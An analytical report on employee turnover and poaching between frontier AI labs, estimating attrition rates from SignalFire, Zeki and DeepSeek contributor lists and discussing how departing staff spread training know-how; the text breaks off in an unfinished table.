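# Staff turnover and poaching between frontier AI labs as a spread of training knowledge

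## What a training run involves and what staff learn from it

Frontier labs are the companies and institutes, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their day. The people who build these models change employers often and take what they learned with them. Rival companies gain from this. Foreign competitors and journalists might too, as might anyone who one day has to check whether a lab is keeping to an agreed limit on the size of its models. How much each of them gains depends on what the departing person knew, which depends largely on which part of the work they did.

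In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left for OpenAI. He co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying nearly every large language model. Google had brought him back only in 2024, in a $2.7 billion deal that also covered part of the research team at Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. His new job is to research model-building methods, Chang (2026) reported in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*.

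Outsiders can only guess what OpenAI learned from him. It was presumably a sense of which designs are worth trying, and perhaps of which ones had disappointed at Google. Shortly before he left, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allotment in favour of another project, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. From that note, the public learned something about priorities inside Google but nothing about how to build a model.

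### The stages of a run

A model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust step by step until the model predicts its training data well. A training run consists of the preparation, the weeks or months of computation that make these adjustments, and the post-training that follows.

Researchers start by training many small models to test ideas, such as a changed architecture or a different mix of data. This stage has no fixed length because it continues alongside the rest of the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, resumed smaller-scale work first, and was still holding back some small experimental runs when a large run restarted on August 28.

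Labs spend more of their computing money on experiments and other development work than on the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings gave the totals, the share was 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax), though MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without one video model. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending.

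A researcher at this stage mostly learns what doesn't work, which is useful. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the frontier which ideas succeed could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. They looked for signs of this in their own figures, reasoning that a follower should need fewer experiments and so spend relatively more on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, and with three companies they call the evidence inconclusive. The channels they list are publications, rumours, training on a rival's outputs and studying how its models behave. They don't list hiring, so even a clear catch-up effect would not by itself show that departing staff caused it.

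Before a lab commits a whole cluster of machines for months, it tests whether promising ideas still work at larger scale. The best-documented case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and its builders later discussed on video. In remarks quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, they said the project began about two years before the discussion, when they knew a large new cluster was coming, and that they worked on it for about a year before starting the run. According to Timewell, a Japanese company that published an account of the project, the team started from GPT-4's stable architecture, added new elements one at a time, and checked that each still helped as the scale grew, because gains in small experiments often vanish or reverse in large ones. For the last six to nine months before launch, the researchers who designed the model worked closely with the engineers responsible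 for the machines so that the model and the machines would suit each other.

Staff who have been through that year know which changes still work at large scale. They also know the lab's own version of the scaling laws, the formulas developers use to predict a large model's performance from that of small ones. The GPT-4.5 team said it was still revising its scaling-law method.

The next stage is pretraining, the main run, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Epoch AI lists training times of about three months: 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for the largest Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3. It does not break these figures down by stage, and its newest frontier entry, Grok 3, dates from February 2025. Runs have probably lengthened since. Epoch AI separately estimated that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year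 since 2020. Extrapolating at that rate from Grok 3's 90 days gives roughly five months by the autumn of 2026. Past about nine months, a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms, and Epoch AI expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029.

The people who keep such a run going learn things that small-scale experiments could not teach them. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and, by the team's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort. Hardware failures were frequent early on, when the machines were new, and dropped as the engineers came to understand them. The team started the run with unresolved issues and fixed them along the way. At one point, several faults with seemingly unrelated symptoms turned out to have a single cause, a bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, the open-source library that the training code used. Staff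 had voted on the likely cause, and this one had received the fewest votes. The bug was in a part of the code that OpenAI's run used but most users never touch.

In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained the model on precisely the same software stack as GPT-4. The engineers could write down some of what they learned, such as the PyTorch bug, which takes a line to describe once found. Other parts are tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. One member of the team compared judging the health of a run from its noisy signals to reading tea leaves.

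A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, staff shape its behaviour, now largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The length of this stage is harder to determine, as a 2026 leak shows. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that Altman told employees in late March that a model codenamed Spud had finished pretraining and that he expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on April 23.

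Taken literally, that leaves about a month for post-training, evaluation and release together, which is probably too short. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), a group of Nvidia employees had already tested the model for several weeks by the release date, so a usable version must have existed by early April or so. In the original report, *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote only that OpenAI had completed the model's "initial development". Pretraining may well have ended some time before the memo. A few weeks to a few months seems a fair guess for post-training. Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. That is too short for a fresh three-month run, so the lab either overlaps its runs or builds several releases from one pretrained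 base.

Post-training staff know which tasks to set, how to score the answers and what goes wrong when the scoring is careless. OpenAI attributes the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, partly to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. The people who wrote the grading rules know how to grade this way, which outsiders can't learn from OpenAI's statement alone.

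Evaluation overlaps with post-training, and for Astra it took at least several weeks, during which OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release. The evaluators began with a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. They suspected that some of the material had appeared in its training data, so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They then had experts direct the model in attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Staff who do this work learn what a model can do and where it misbehaves before the public does, but they may not know how it was trained.

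Release takes days or weeks. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra would come soon, opened it to a limited set of organisations on September 3, and said paying customers would get it in the days after that. By then, many people in sales, legal work and product design who had no part in the training are involved. Catherine Wu, a product leader who had helped turn Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code from an internal experiment into a commercial success, moved to OpenAI in 2026. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* described her new job as being on the core products team. Her move is a loss for Anthropic, but she is best placed to bring OpenAI an understanding of what programmers want from such a tool, rather than a recipe for training the model inside it.

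### Know-how and facts about a run

Staff learn two kinds of things from a training run. The first is training know-how, which covers the methods, settings, data recipes, failed attempts and engineering skill involved in training a strong model. It helps whoever receives it build a model. The second is facts about the run, including that it took place, when and where, how large it was and what it produced. These facts are of little use to someone trying to repeat the run.

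A person can know facts about a training run without knowing how to carry one out. Every OpenAI employee who got Altman's memo about Spud, whether an engineer or an accountant, knew that a major new model existed, what its codename was and roughly when it would be ready. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that Astra came out of OpenAI's largest run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) at its Stargate site in Texas, but these details don't teach readers how to train it.

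In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI chose Uday Ruddarraju to lead its whole computing organisation. He had led infrastructure engineering at xAI until he joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti leaves role and will become adviser*. He took with him what he learned at xAI about building and running large clusters, and much of it is presumably still useful. He should know no more than any other outsider about the runs that xAI has started since he left. Unlike facts about a particular run, know-how carries over to the next project, though it too goes out of date.

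The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A rival's success with a certain approach is a fact about its run and also a hint about where to look. Denain and Wu include learning that something is possible among the ways followers catch up. But such a hint leaves nearly all of the work to do.

### Where the knowledge goes

Shazeer, Ruddarraju and Wu each went to a rival firm. Moves to rivals are the most visible kind of departure and the kind labs spend the most money fighting over. The rival mainly wants the person's know-how.

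Staff can also take their know-how to labs in other countries, where it may be worth even more. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. A lab with so much less hardware has to get more out of each chip, and someone who already knows which experiments to skip would save it a good part of its budget. This gives labs abroad a reason to recruit such people, though it doesn't show that they succeed.

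The press and the public receive mostly facts, along with opinions about how a lab conducts itself. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, quit after three and a half years and argued in an *Atlantic* essay on October 3, 2026 that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Reporters also learn things that a lab would rather not announce. In 2023 Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* that OpenAI had begun a model in late 2022 and abandoned it before it became a product.

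If several states agreed to limit the computation used to train any one model, people who leave AI labs could help governments check compliance. Each would be a possible witness who might know whether a forbidden run took place and was no longer under the employer's daily control. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in 2026, the public had little beyond the company's word for it, whereas the engineers who operate the clusters could see whether the machines were training. Departures also weaken the limit itself, because labs can train equally strong models with less computation as know-how spreads. A limit that prevents a lab from training a particular model this year may allow it a few years later. A limit on the final run alone would also leave out the experiments, where most of the money goes and much of the know-how originates. How useful leavers would be as witnesses depends on how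 many there are each year, what they are willing to say and how much they knew. Employees who read in a memo that Spud's initial development was complete could have reported that a new model was on its way, but they could not have learned from the memo how much computation had gone into it.

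## How many people leave a lab each year

Frontier labs rarely publish how many of their staff leave, so estimates come from outside firms that count job changes in people's career histories. The two main datasets suggest that Anthropic loses between 4% and 11% of its staff a year and OpenAI between 14% and 20%. Google DeepMind was losing about 12% a year until 2025 and may be losing more now. The ranges are wide because the two firms measured different things in different years, and both worked from incomplete records.

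### What retention implies

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured the share of employees still at each lab two years after joining. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The career histories came from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. SignalFire left out xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek because they were too new to have records for all of 2023 and 2024. The Meta figure covers the whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

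Two-year retention can be converted into a yearly departure rate by assuming that every employee is equally likely to leave at any moment. Two-year retention S is then e^(−2λ), where λ is the yearly rate, so λ = −ln(S)/2. This gives 0.20 for OpenAI, where S is 0.67, 0.11 for Anthropic, 0.12 for DeepMind and 0.22 for Meta. A rate of 0.20 means that the number of people who leave in a year is 20% of the average headcount. Of 100 people employed at the start of a year, about 18 rather than 20 would leave during it, because the group shrinks as people leave.

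These rates are not unusual for the technology industry. According to SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), just over 52% of engineers at major technology companies stayed for four years in 2024, down from nearly 59% in 2015. The yearly departure rate therefore rose from 0.13 to 0.16. Anthropic and DeepMind kept people somewhat better than these companies, and OpenAI somewhat worse.

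A constant rate is only an approximation. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9% a year, well below the 0.16 that follows from four-year tenure. The two studies cover slightly different companies, but the most likely reason for the gap is that recent hires leave more readily than people who have been there for ten years, and a retention study follows people from the day they are hired. Nearly everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI is a recent hire, so the retention rate is probably the better guide there, but it may be too high for Google's longer-serving staff. Meta's 0.22 is also harder to interpret because LinkedIn profiles don't show whether someone quit or lost the job, and Meta laid off thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023.

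SignalFire also counted moves between the labs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*, 8.2 engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way, and 10.6 went from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who went back. These ratios depend partly on company size, so the first doesn't show that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, as SignalFire describes it. According to Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023 while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, so OpenAI had between 2.6 and 4.4 times as many people who could move. Per head, its engineers were perhaps two to three times as likely to switch, which is still a clear preference for Anthropic.

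The counts behind these ratios are probably small. A company of 300 people with a departure rate of 11% loses about 33 a year, and only a few of those would go to any one rival. Two or three moves from Anthropic to OpenAI that were missing from LinkedIn would change the ratio substantially.

### What arrivals and departures imply

Zeki Data, a British company, uses records of scientific and technical staff to predict which technology firms will innovate (Zeki Data, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results of a study of ten employers that the company shared with Fortune magazine in August 2026. The study covers 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs, including research scientists, machine-learning engineers and "members of technical staff". It excludes managers, executives, interns and anyone in a non-technical role.

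Zeki compares how many people a company hires with how many it loses, rather than following a group of hires over time. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

A high ratio of hires to departures doesn't mean that few people leave. If two labs each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 200, but one hires 1,200 and the other 300, their ratios are 6 and 1.5, even though the same number of people left with what they knew. Young companies tend to have high ratios because they hire fast. SignalFire itself cautioned, as OODA Loop reported, that Meta and Google shouldn't be expected to grow as quickly as the newcomers.

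Calculating the number of leavers from the ratio also requires the lab's growth rate. If r people arrive for each one who leaves, each departure comes with a net gain of r − 1 people, so a lab whose headcount grows by a fraction g over the year has departures equal to g/(r − 1) of its starting headcount. Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Annual departures are therefore 0.97/4.7, or 21%, of starting headcount at OpenAI and 1.52/21, or 7%, at Anthropic. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers and engineers in January, it would have hired about 1,180 during the year and lost about 210.

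OpenAI's 21% is close to the 0.20 from the retention data, but the two figures have different denominators. The 21% is a share of headcount at the start of the year, yet some of the people who left had joined during the year. This makes the figure too high for a fast-growing lab. If hiring and departures are both constant fractions of headcount, exits as a share of average headcount are ln(1 + g)/(r − 1). That gives 14% for OpenAI and 4% for Anthropic, which are the figures to compare with 0.20 and 0.11.

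| Lab | Two-year retention | Yearly rate from retention | Arrivals per departure, 2025 | Yearly headcount growth | Exits, share of staff at start of year | Exits, share of average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 22 | 152% | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 5.7 | 97% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | no figure | 27% | unknown | unknown |
| Meta | 64% | 0.22 | 3 | no figure | unknown | unknown |

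Both methods show OpenAI losing people much faster than Anthropic. Zeki's rates are lower than SignalFire's, by more than a quarter for OpenAI and more than half for Anthropic. Some of the difference between the two sources may be real change, because they cover different periods. The employees in SignalFire's data had joined by spring 2023 and finished their second year by spring 2025, whereas Zeki's ratios are for 2025. Staff at both labs had more to lose by leaving in 2025 because their shares had become far more valuable. Andrew Benson, whose company Hill.com tracks shareholdings in private firms, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would give up, according to Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán*.

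The growth rates are also averages since 2022, so they only roughly match ratios from a single year. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's stock-market filing that headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026. Fivefold in 21 months is about 150% a year, almost exactly Zeki's figure for Anthropic. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56% over roughly the past year. The number of technical staff therefore grew a little more slowly than total headcount, perhaps by 130% a year. That would lower Anthropic's exits only slightly, from 7% to 6% of the staff at the start of the year.

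SignalFire's August 2025 study claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing people, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The claim is plausible for Meta, since Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives two engineers hired for each one who left, not far from Zeki's 3. But if Anthropic had hired only three people for each one it lost while growing by 152%, then 76% of its January staff would have had to leave within the year, far more than observers of the company believe.

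Job titles may explain the discrepancy. SignalFire counts people whose titles match standard engineering roles and leaves out ambiguous titles. Anthropic and OpenAI call much of their technical staff "member of technical staff", a title that Zeki includes. If SignalFire missed many of these people, its ratio for the two labs describes a minority of their engineers.

### DeepMind's losses

DeepMind is the only lab for which Zeki has published a change over time. If its headcount grew by 27% every year, a ratio of 12 hires per departure would mean that 2% of its staff left in a year, and a ratio of 2 would mean 27%. Neither extreme is likely, because the 27% is an average and growth was probably faster when the ratio was high. At a ratio of 2, departures equal net growth, so if DeepMind is now growing by 10% a year, it is also losing 10% of its staff a year. That would be no higher than the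 0.12 from SignalFire's older data.

The starting point of 12 is also suspect. In April 2023, at the start of that quarter, Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind. Hundreds of people may have changed the employer on their profiles without changing jobs. If Zeki counted them as arrivals, the merger inflated the ratio, and some of the later fall is only a return to normal. Nolan doesn't report whether it did. The end point is provisional too, since Zeki compiled its data in August, before the third quarter ended.

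Other evidence suggests that the increase in departures is real. A writer for Fortune (2026) remembered DeepMind boasting that nobody ever left. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic within 48 hours of Shazeer's move to OpenAI. In August Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left with two colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Google thus lost all three of Gemini's co-leads, Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals, in about three months. Zeki's count may miss some of these people because it excludes managers and executives.

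Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons for the exits, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked the lab's shift from open-ended science towards Gemini. Hiring has also become harder. DeepMind accounted for 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26.

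Zeki found that 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026 went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% includes people who joined other labs or founded their own.

DeepMind probably employs more language-model specialists than it did a year ago, although Zeki also reports a net loss in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. These were the specialty of 19.2% of the leavers and 15.6% of the people who joined. But two people joined for every one who left, so 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and the 200 arrivals about 31. Their number would fall only if DeepMind hired fewer than 1.23 people per leaver. The newcomers may know less about how Gemini was built, though. The lab also lost ground in computer vision and gained it in robotics, in AI for controlling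 physical machines, and in machine learning for science.

Of the 29 authors Zeki lists for the 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have since left DeepMind. Over five years, that is a departure rate of 0.12 a year, the same rate that SignalFire's retention figure implies for the whole lab. The timing was unusual, though, because Jumper and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, left for Anthropic within a short time of each other.

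### How reliable the figures are

SignalFire's retention figure for Anthropic comes from a small group. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so only about 100 to 150 people could have completed two years there by the time of the study. With 100 people, chance could easily shift the result by eight points either way. Retention of 72% would mean a yearly departure rate of 0.16, and 88% would mean 0.06. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is therefore not evidence of a real difference. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably real, since OpenAI's group was several times larger.

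The figure is also old, though people often quote it as if it were current. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described it as the retention rate of employees hired over the last two years, but SignalFire's definition covers only people hired before that period. SignalFire was still citing the 80% figure in January 2026. Its June 2026 edition has a chapter on how many recruiters, lawyers and accountants the frontier labs employ. The chapter has no new retention figures, so it doesn't show what share of the thousands of people hired in 2024 or 2025 have stayed.

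Both datasets depend on people keeping their public profiles up to date, and people with the most reason to hide a move are the least likely to do so. In the summer of 2025 two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly left Anthropic for Meta, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* noted that neither had changed his profile. Someone who has quit DeepMind but must take six or twelve months of paid leave before joining a rival may also keep listing DeepMind as an employer. Such errors make attrition look lower than it is, at least for a while. Zeki acknowledges that relying on public information may lead it to undercount staff.

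Outside estimates of headcount can also be far off. In November 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeated an estimate that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees. The company's own figure was about 5,300, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). The lower number was probably out of date, since Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) had put headcount at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025.

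SignalFire invests in start-ups and advertises the software behind its study as a way to help them recruit, and Zeki sells its data. Neither has an obvious reason to favour one lab over another, and SignalFire's list of notable investments includes none of the four. But a ranking with a clear winner gets more attention than a table with wide error margins, and neither firm's published results include error margins.

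A short median tenure can reflect fast hiring rather than departures. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A company that grows by 152% a year doubles every nine months, so half its staff would have joined within the past nine months even if nobody had ever left. If the estimate is right, though, half of Anthropic's employees have been there too briefly to see a large model through from the first experiments to release.

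### Figures from the labs themselves

Anthropic has disclosed more than its rivals, mostly because it was preparing to go public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. Rai's and TechRadar's accounts of its filings give headcount growth and personnel costs, but not the number of people who left. A report by the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, used internal employment records to describe the changing mix of jobs. According to Financial Express, the share of junior people among technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, but its account of the report gives no attrition rate. DeepMind did not respond when Fortune asked about Zeki's findings.

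If 56% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are technical, it has nearly 3,000 technical staff. At the two yearly rates worked out above, between about 130 and 310 of them would leave over the next year. Even the lower number exceeds the 85 people who worked at Anthropic in any role at the start of 2023. As a lab grows, the number of knowledgeable people who leave each year can rise even if its attrition rate stays low.

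The departure rate may not stay low. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings that day. Hill.com estimated that about 5,100 of the 5,300 staff held stock worth more than $1 million. If the prospect of a listing kept people from leaving, some of them now have less reason to stay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reportedly worried before the listing that large sums would make it harder to keep employees who care about the company's mission.

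These rates all cover whole workforces or broad groups of technical staff, not just the smaller group who train frontier models. Zeki's figures include many researchers and engineers who have never worked on a large training run, and SignalFire's retention figures for the labs include salespeople and lawyers. People who have worked on a run might leave more often than their colleagues, because rivals want them most, or less often, because they hold the most stock and have the most interesting work. Measuring their turnover requires a list of who worked on a particular model and who has since left. A few labs provide this in their technical reports, marking contributors who have left with an asterisk.

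## How many people leave during and after one training run

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, ends the technical report for each of its models with a list of contributors, and puts an asterisk beside anyone who had left the team by the time it drew up the list. Many of the same people appear on successive lists, so the lists also show how many of the staff from one training run were still there a year or two later.

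### Marks in four reports

DeepSeek sorts its contributors into groups. The largest group, research and engineering, contains nearly everyone who could have learned how to train the model. The table gives a hand count of that group in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Date of report | Research and engineering names | Marked as departed | Share marked |
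|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 150 | 10 | 6.7% |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 211 | 8 | 3.8% |
| V4 | April 2026 | 270 | 10 | 3.7% |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 465 | 9 | 1.9% |

The V4 count agrees with TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026), which gives 10 marked names on a list of nearly 300.

The share of marked names fell by more than two thirds in under two years, but this doesn't mean that DeepSeek became better at keeping people. Hiring tripled the length of the list, and the time between reports shrank from a year to about five months, so fewer people had time to leave. DeepSeek also drops most leavers from the list after one report. None of the ten people marked in V4 appears in V4.1-Flash, and only three of the eight marked in V3.2 appear in V4.

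Dividing the new marks in each report by the average length of the list and by the time since the previous report allows a fairer comparison. It gives yearly rates of about 4% for V3.2, 7% for V4 and 6% for V4.1-Flash. These rates underestimate departures because some people leave without ever getting a mark, but they don't show a decline.

The V4 list also gives a rough measure of how many people leave while a model is still in development. Seven of its ten marked people were unmarked on the V3.2 list in December 2025, so they left in roughly the last five months before V4 came out. These seven are about 3% of the V4 team.

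Fewer people leave during the main computation because it is short. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 chips. If 8% of the team left each year, roughly the rate the later lists imply, about two of the 150 would have left in that time.

### The V3 team over 21 months

The 140 people without a mark in the V3 report were presumably still at DeepSeek when it finished the list, no later than the report's revision in February 2025. The next table shows their status on the later list. "Missing" means that the name appears in none of that list's groups, including business and data annotation.

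| Later list | Time since V3 | Marked | Missing | Gone in total | Share of the 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 12 months | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6% |
| V4 | 16 months | 6 | 9 | 15 | 11% |
| V4.1-Flash | about 21 months | 3 | 15 | 18 | 13% |

DeepSeek's V3 team lost 18 of 140 people in 21 months, a yearly departure rate of 0.08. SignalFire's retention figures imply rates of 0.11 for Anthropic and 0.20 for OpenAI. The comparison is loose because SignalFire's figures cover only recent hires, while the V3 team included people who had been at DeepSeek for years.

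Nine of the ten people marked as departed in the V3 report are also absent from the later lists. In total, 27 of the 150 researchers and engineers named on V3, or 18%, had apparently left by September 2026. Those who remained had many new colleagues, since only about a quarter of the researchers and engineers named on V4.1-Flash were also named on V3.

Some of the missing people may still work at DeepSeek but not have contributed to the later model. This is probably rare, since none of the nine people missing from V4's list appear on the V4.1-Flash list, even though it is much longer and has a business section of more than a hundred names.

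Spelling is a bigger problem, because DeepSeek lists some people by initials in one report and apparently by full name in another, such as "Z.F. Wu" and "Zuofan Wu", or "Y.K. Li" and "YuKun Li". The table counts each of five such pairs as one person. Without these matches, 23 of the 140 (16%) would count as gone. Matching can also miss departures, because different people can share a name. V4 lists two people called Yao Li, and if the one who worked on V3 left while another stayed, comparing names would not reveal it.

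The V3.2 list provides a second test over a shorter period. Of its 203 unmarked research and engineering names, 16 or 17 had left by September 2026, nine months later. The uncertain case may be someone who switched to an English first name. The yearly rate is about 0.11, somewhat higher than for the V3 team.

Of the 203 people, 130 had already been on the V3 list without a mark, and eight of them left. Of the other 73, nearly all newcomers, eight or nine left. Newcomers were therefore about twice as likely to leave, which fits the higher turnover among recent hires elsewhere. But with so few departures in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

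### What the marks miss

Of the 18 V3 team members who had left by September 2026, 12 were marked as departed in at least one report. The other six names disappeared without a mark, so counting only marks would have missed a third of the departures. Two of these six people had first moved to the business section. DeepSeek has no obligation to credit people who left before it started serious work on a model, so a name can drop out between two reports with no sign that the person has left.

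A mark also doesn't show why someone left. Some of the people marked are probably interns or visiting students whose term ended, and who know less than a senior engineer who spent years on the models. The name Haotian Xu is marked on the V4.1-Flash list but missing from the V4 list from five months earlier, which would fit a short placement. Yiyang Ma was marked in the V3 report but appeared without a mark on the V3.2 list a year later. That would fit either an intern who later took a permanent job or an employee who quit and returned.

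The lists also mark only people who had left by the time DeepSeek published the report, unless DeepSeek later revises it. Readers often mistake the number of asterisks for the total number of people a run has lost. The V3 report marks 10 people as having left, and later lists raise the count to 27.

A count of who has left can go out of date within months, as happened with R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. At the start of 2026, DeepSeek published a revised R1 paper with 64 more pages. *Core Chinese research team behind cutting-edge AI model R1 remains intact* concluded from the paper's author list that the company had kept all 18 of its core scientists and many of the 176 contributors. In April, DeepSeek's V4 report marked two of those 18 as having left: Daya Guo, the first-named author of the R1 paper, and Haowei Zhang.

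### Where DeepSeek's leavers went

Guo went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to help develop its large models. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on how the company's stock options are valued. LatePost relied on unnamed sources, so the pay figure is less certain than the move itself.

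He was one of several to leave. According to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, at least five key researchers had left since the second half of 2025 for Tencent (which makes WeChat), Xiaomi (phones and cars), ByteDance, and DeepRoute.ai (self-driving technology). They had worked on base models (the product of pretraining), reasoning, multimodal systems, and OCR (recognizing text in images), so between them they knew about most stages of building a model.

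All four employers are Chinese. This is unsurprising, because more than half of DeepSeek's researchers have never had an affiliation outside China (Hoover Institution, 2026). Three of the four employers had other large businesses before they began building language models.

The press figure of five and the ten marks in V4 count different things. The V3.2 report had already marked three of the ten people in December 2025, so their departures were public before April. The five are researchers whom journalists considered important enough to follow to a new job. Much less is publicly known about the others, who may have gone to a smaller firm, to a university or out of AI altogether.

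### Other teams

By Zeki's count, DeepMind has lost 45% of its AlphaFold 2 authors in five years. At the present rate, DeepSeek will lose about a third of the 140 people on its V3 team over the same length of time. The two projects are quite different, because AlphaFold was a scientific system with a small team of specialists, while the V3 list includes many engineers who ran machines and wrote software.

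A small team can lose its people much faster. Meta's paper on its first Llama language model, published in February 2023, had 14 authors. By October, four of them (Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril) were also authors of the paper on Mistral 7B, the first model from Mistral AI, a French start-up that Lample and Lacroix had co-founded. Meta had lost at least 29% of the Llama paper's authors to one competitor in under eight months.

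Departures from the Llama team show why a yearly rate is a poor guide for a group of this size. Four friends or close colleagues who found a company together are making more or less one decision, not four independent ones. The three people from the AlphaFold 2 paper who went to Anthropic were a similar loss.

### A team of 200

Suppose a lab in 2026 has 200 people working on a large model. If people leave at a constant rate, 200 × (1 − S^(t/2)) of them would have left after t years, where S is the fraction who stay at least two years. With Anthropic's two-year retention of 80%, 200 × (1 − 0.80^0.25), or about 11 people, would have left after six months.

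The table shows the result for each lab's retention figure. The middle column covers 18 months, roughly how long a project like GPT-4.5 might take with a year of work before the main run and six months of pretraining and post-training.

| Retention taken from | Gone after 6 months | Gone after 18 months | Gone after 2 years |
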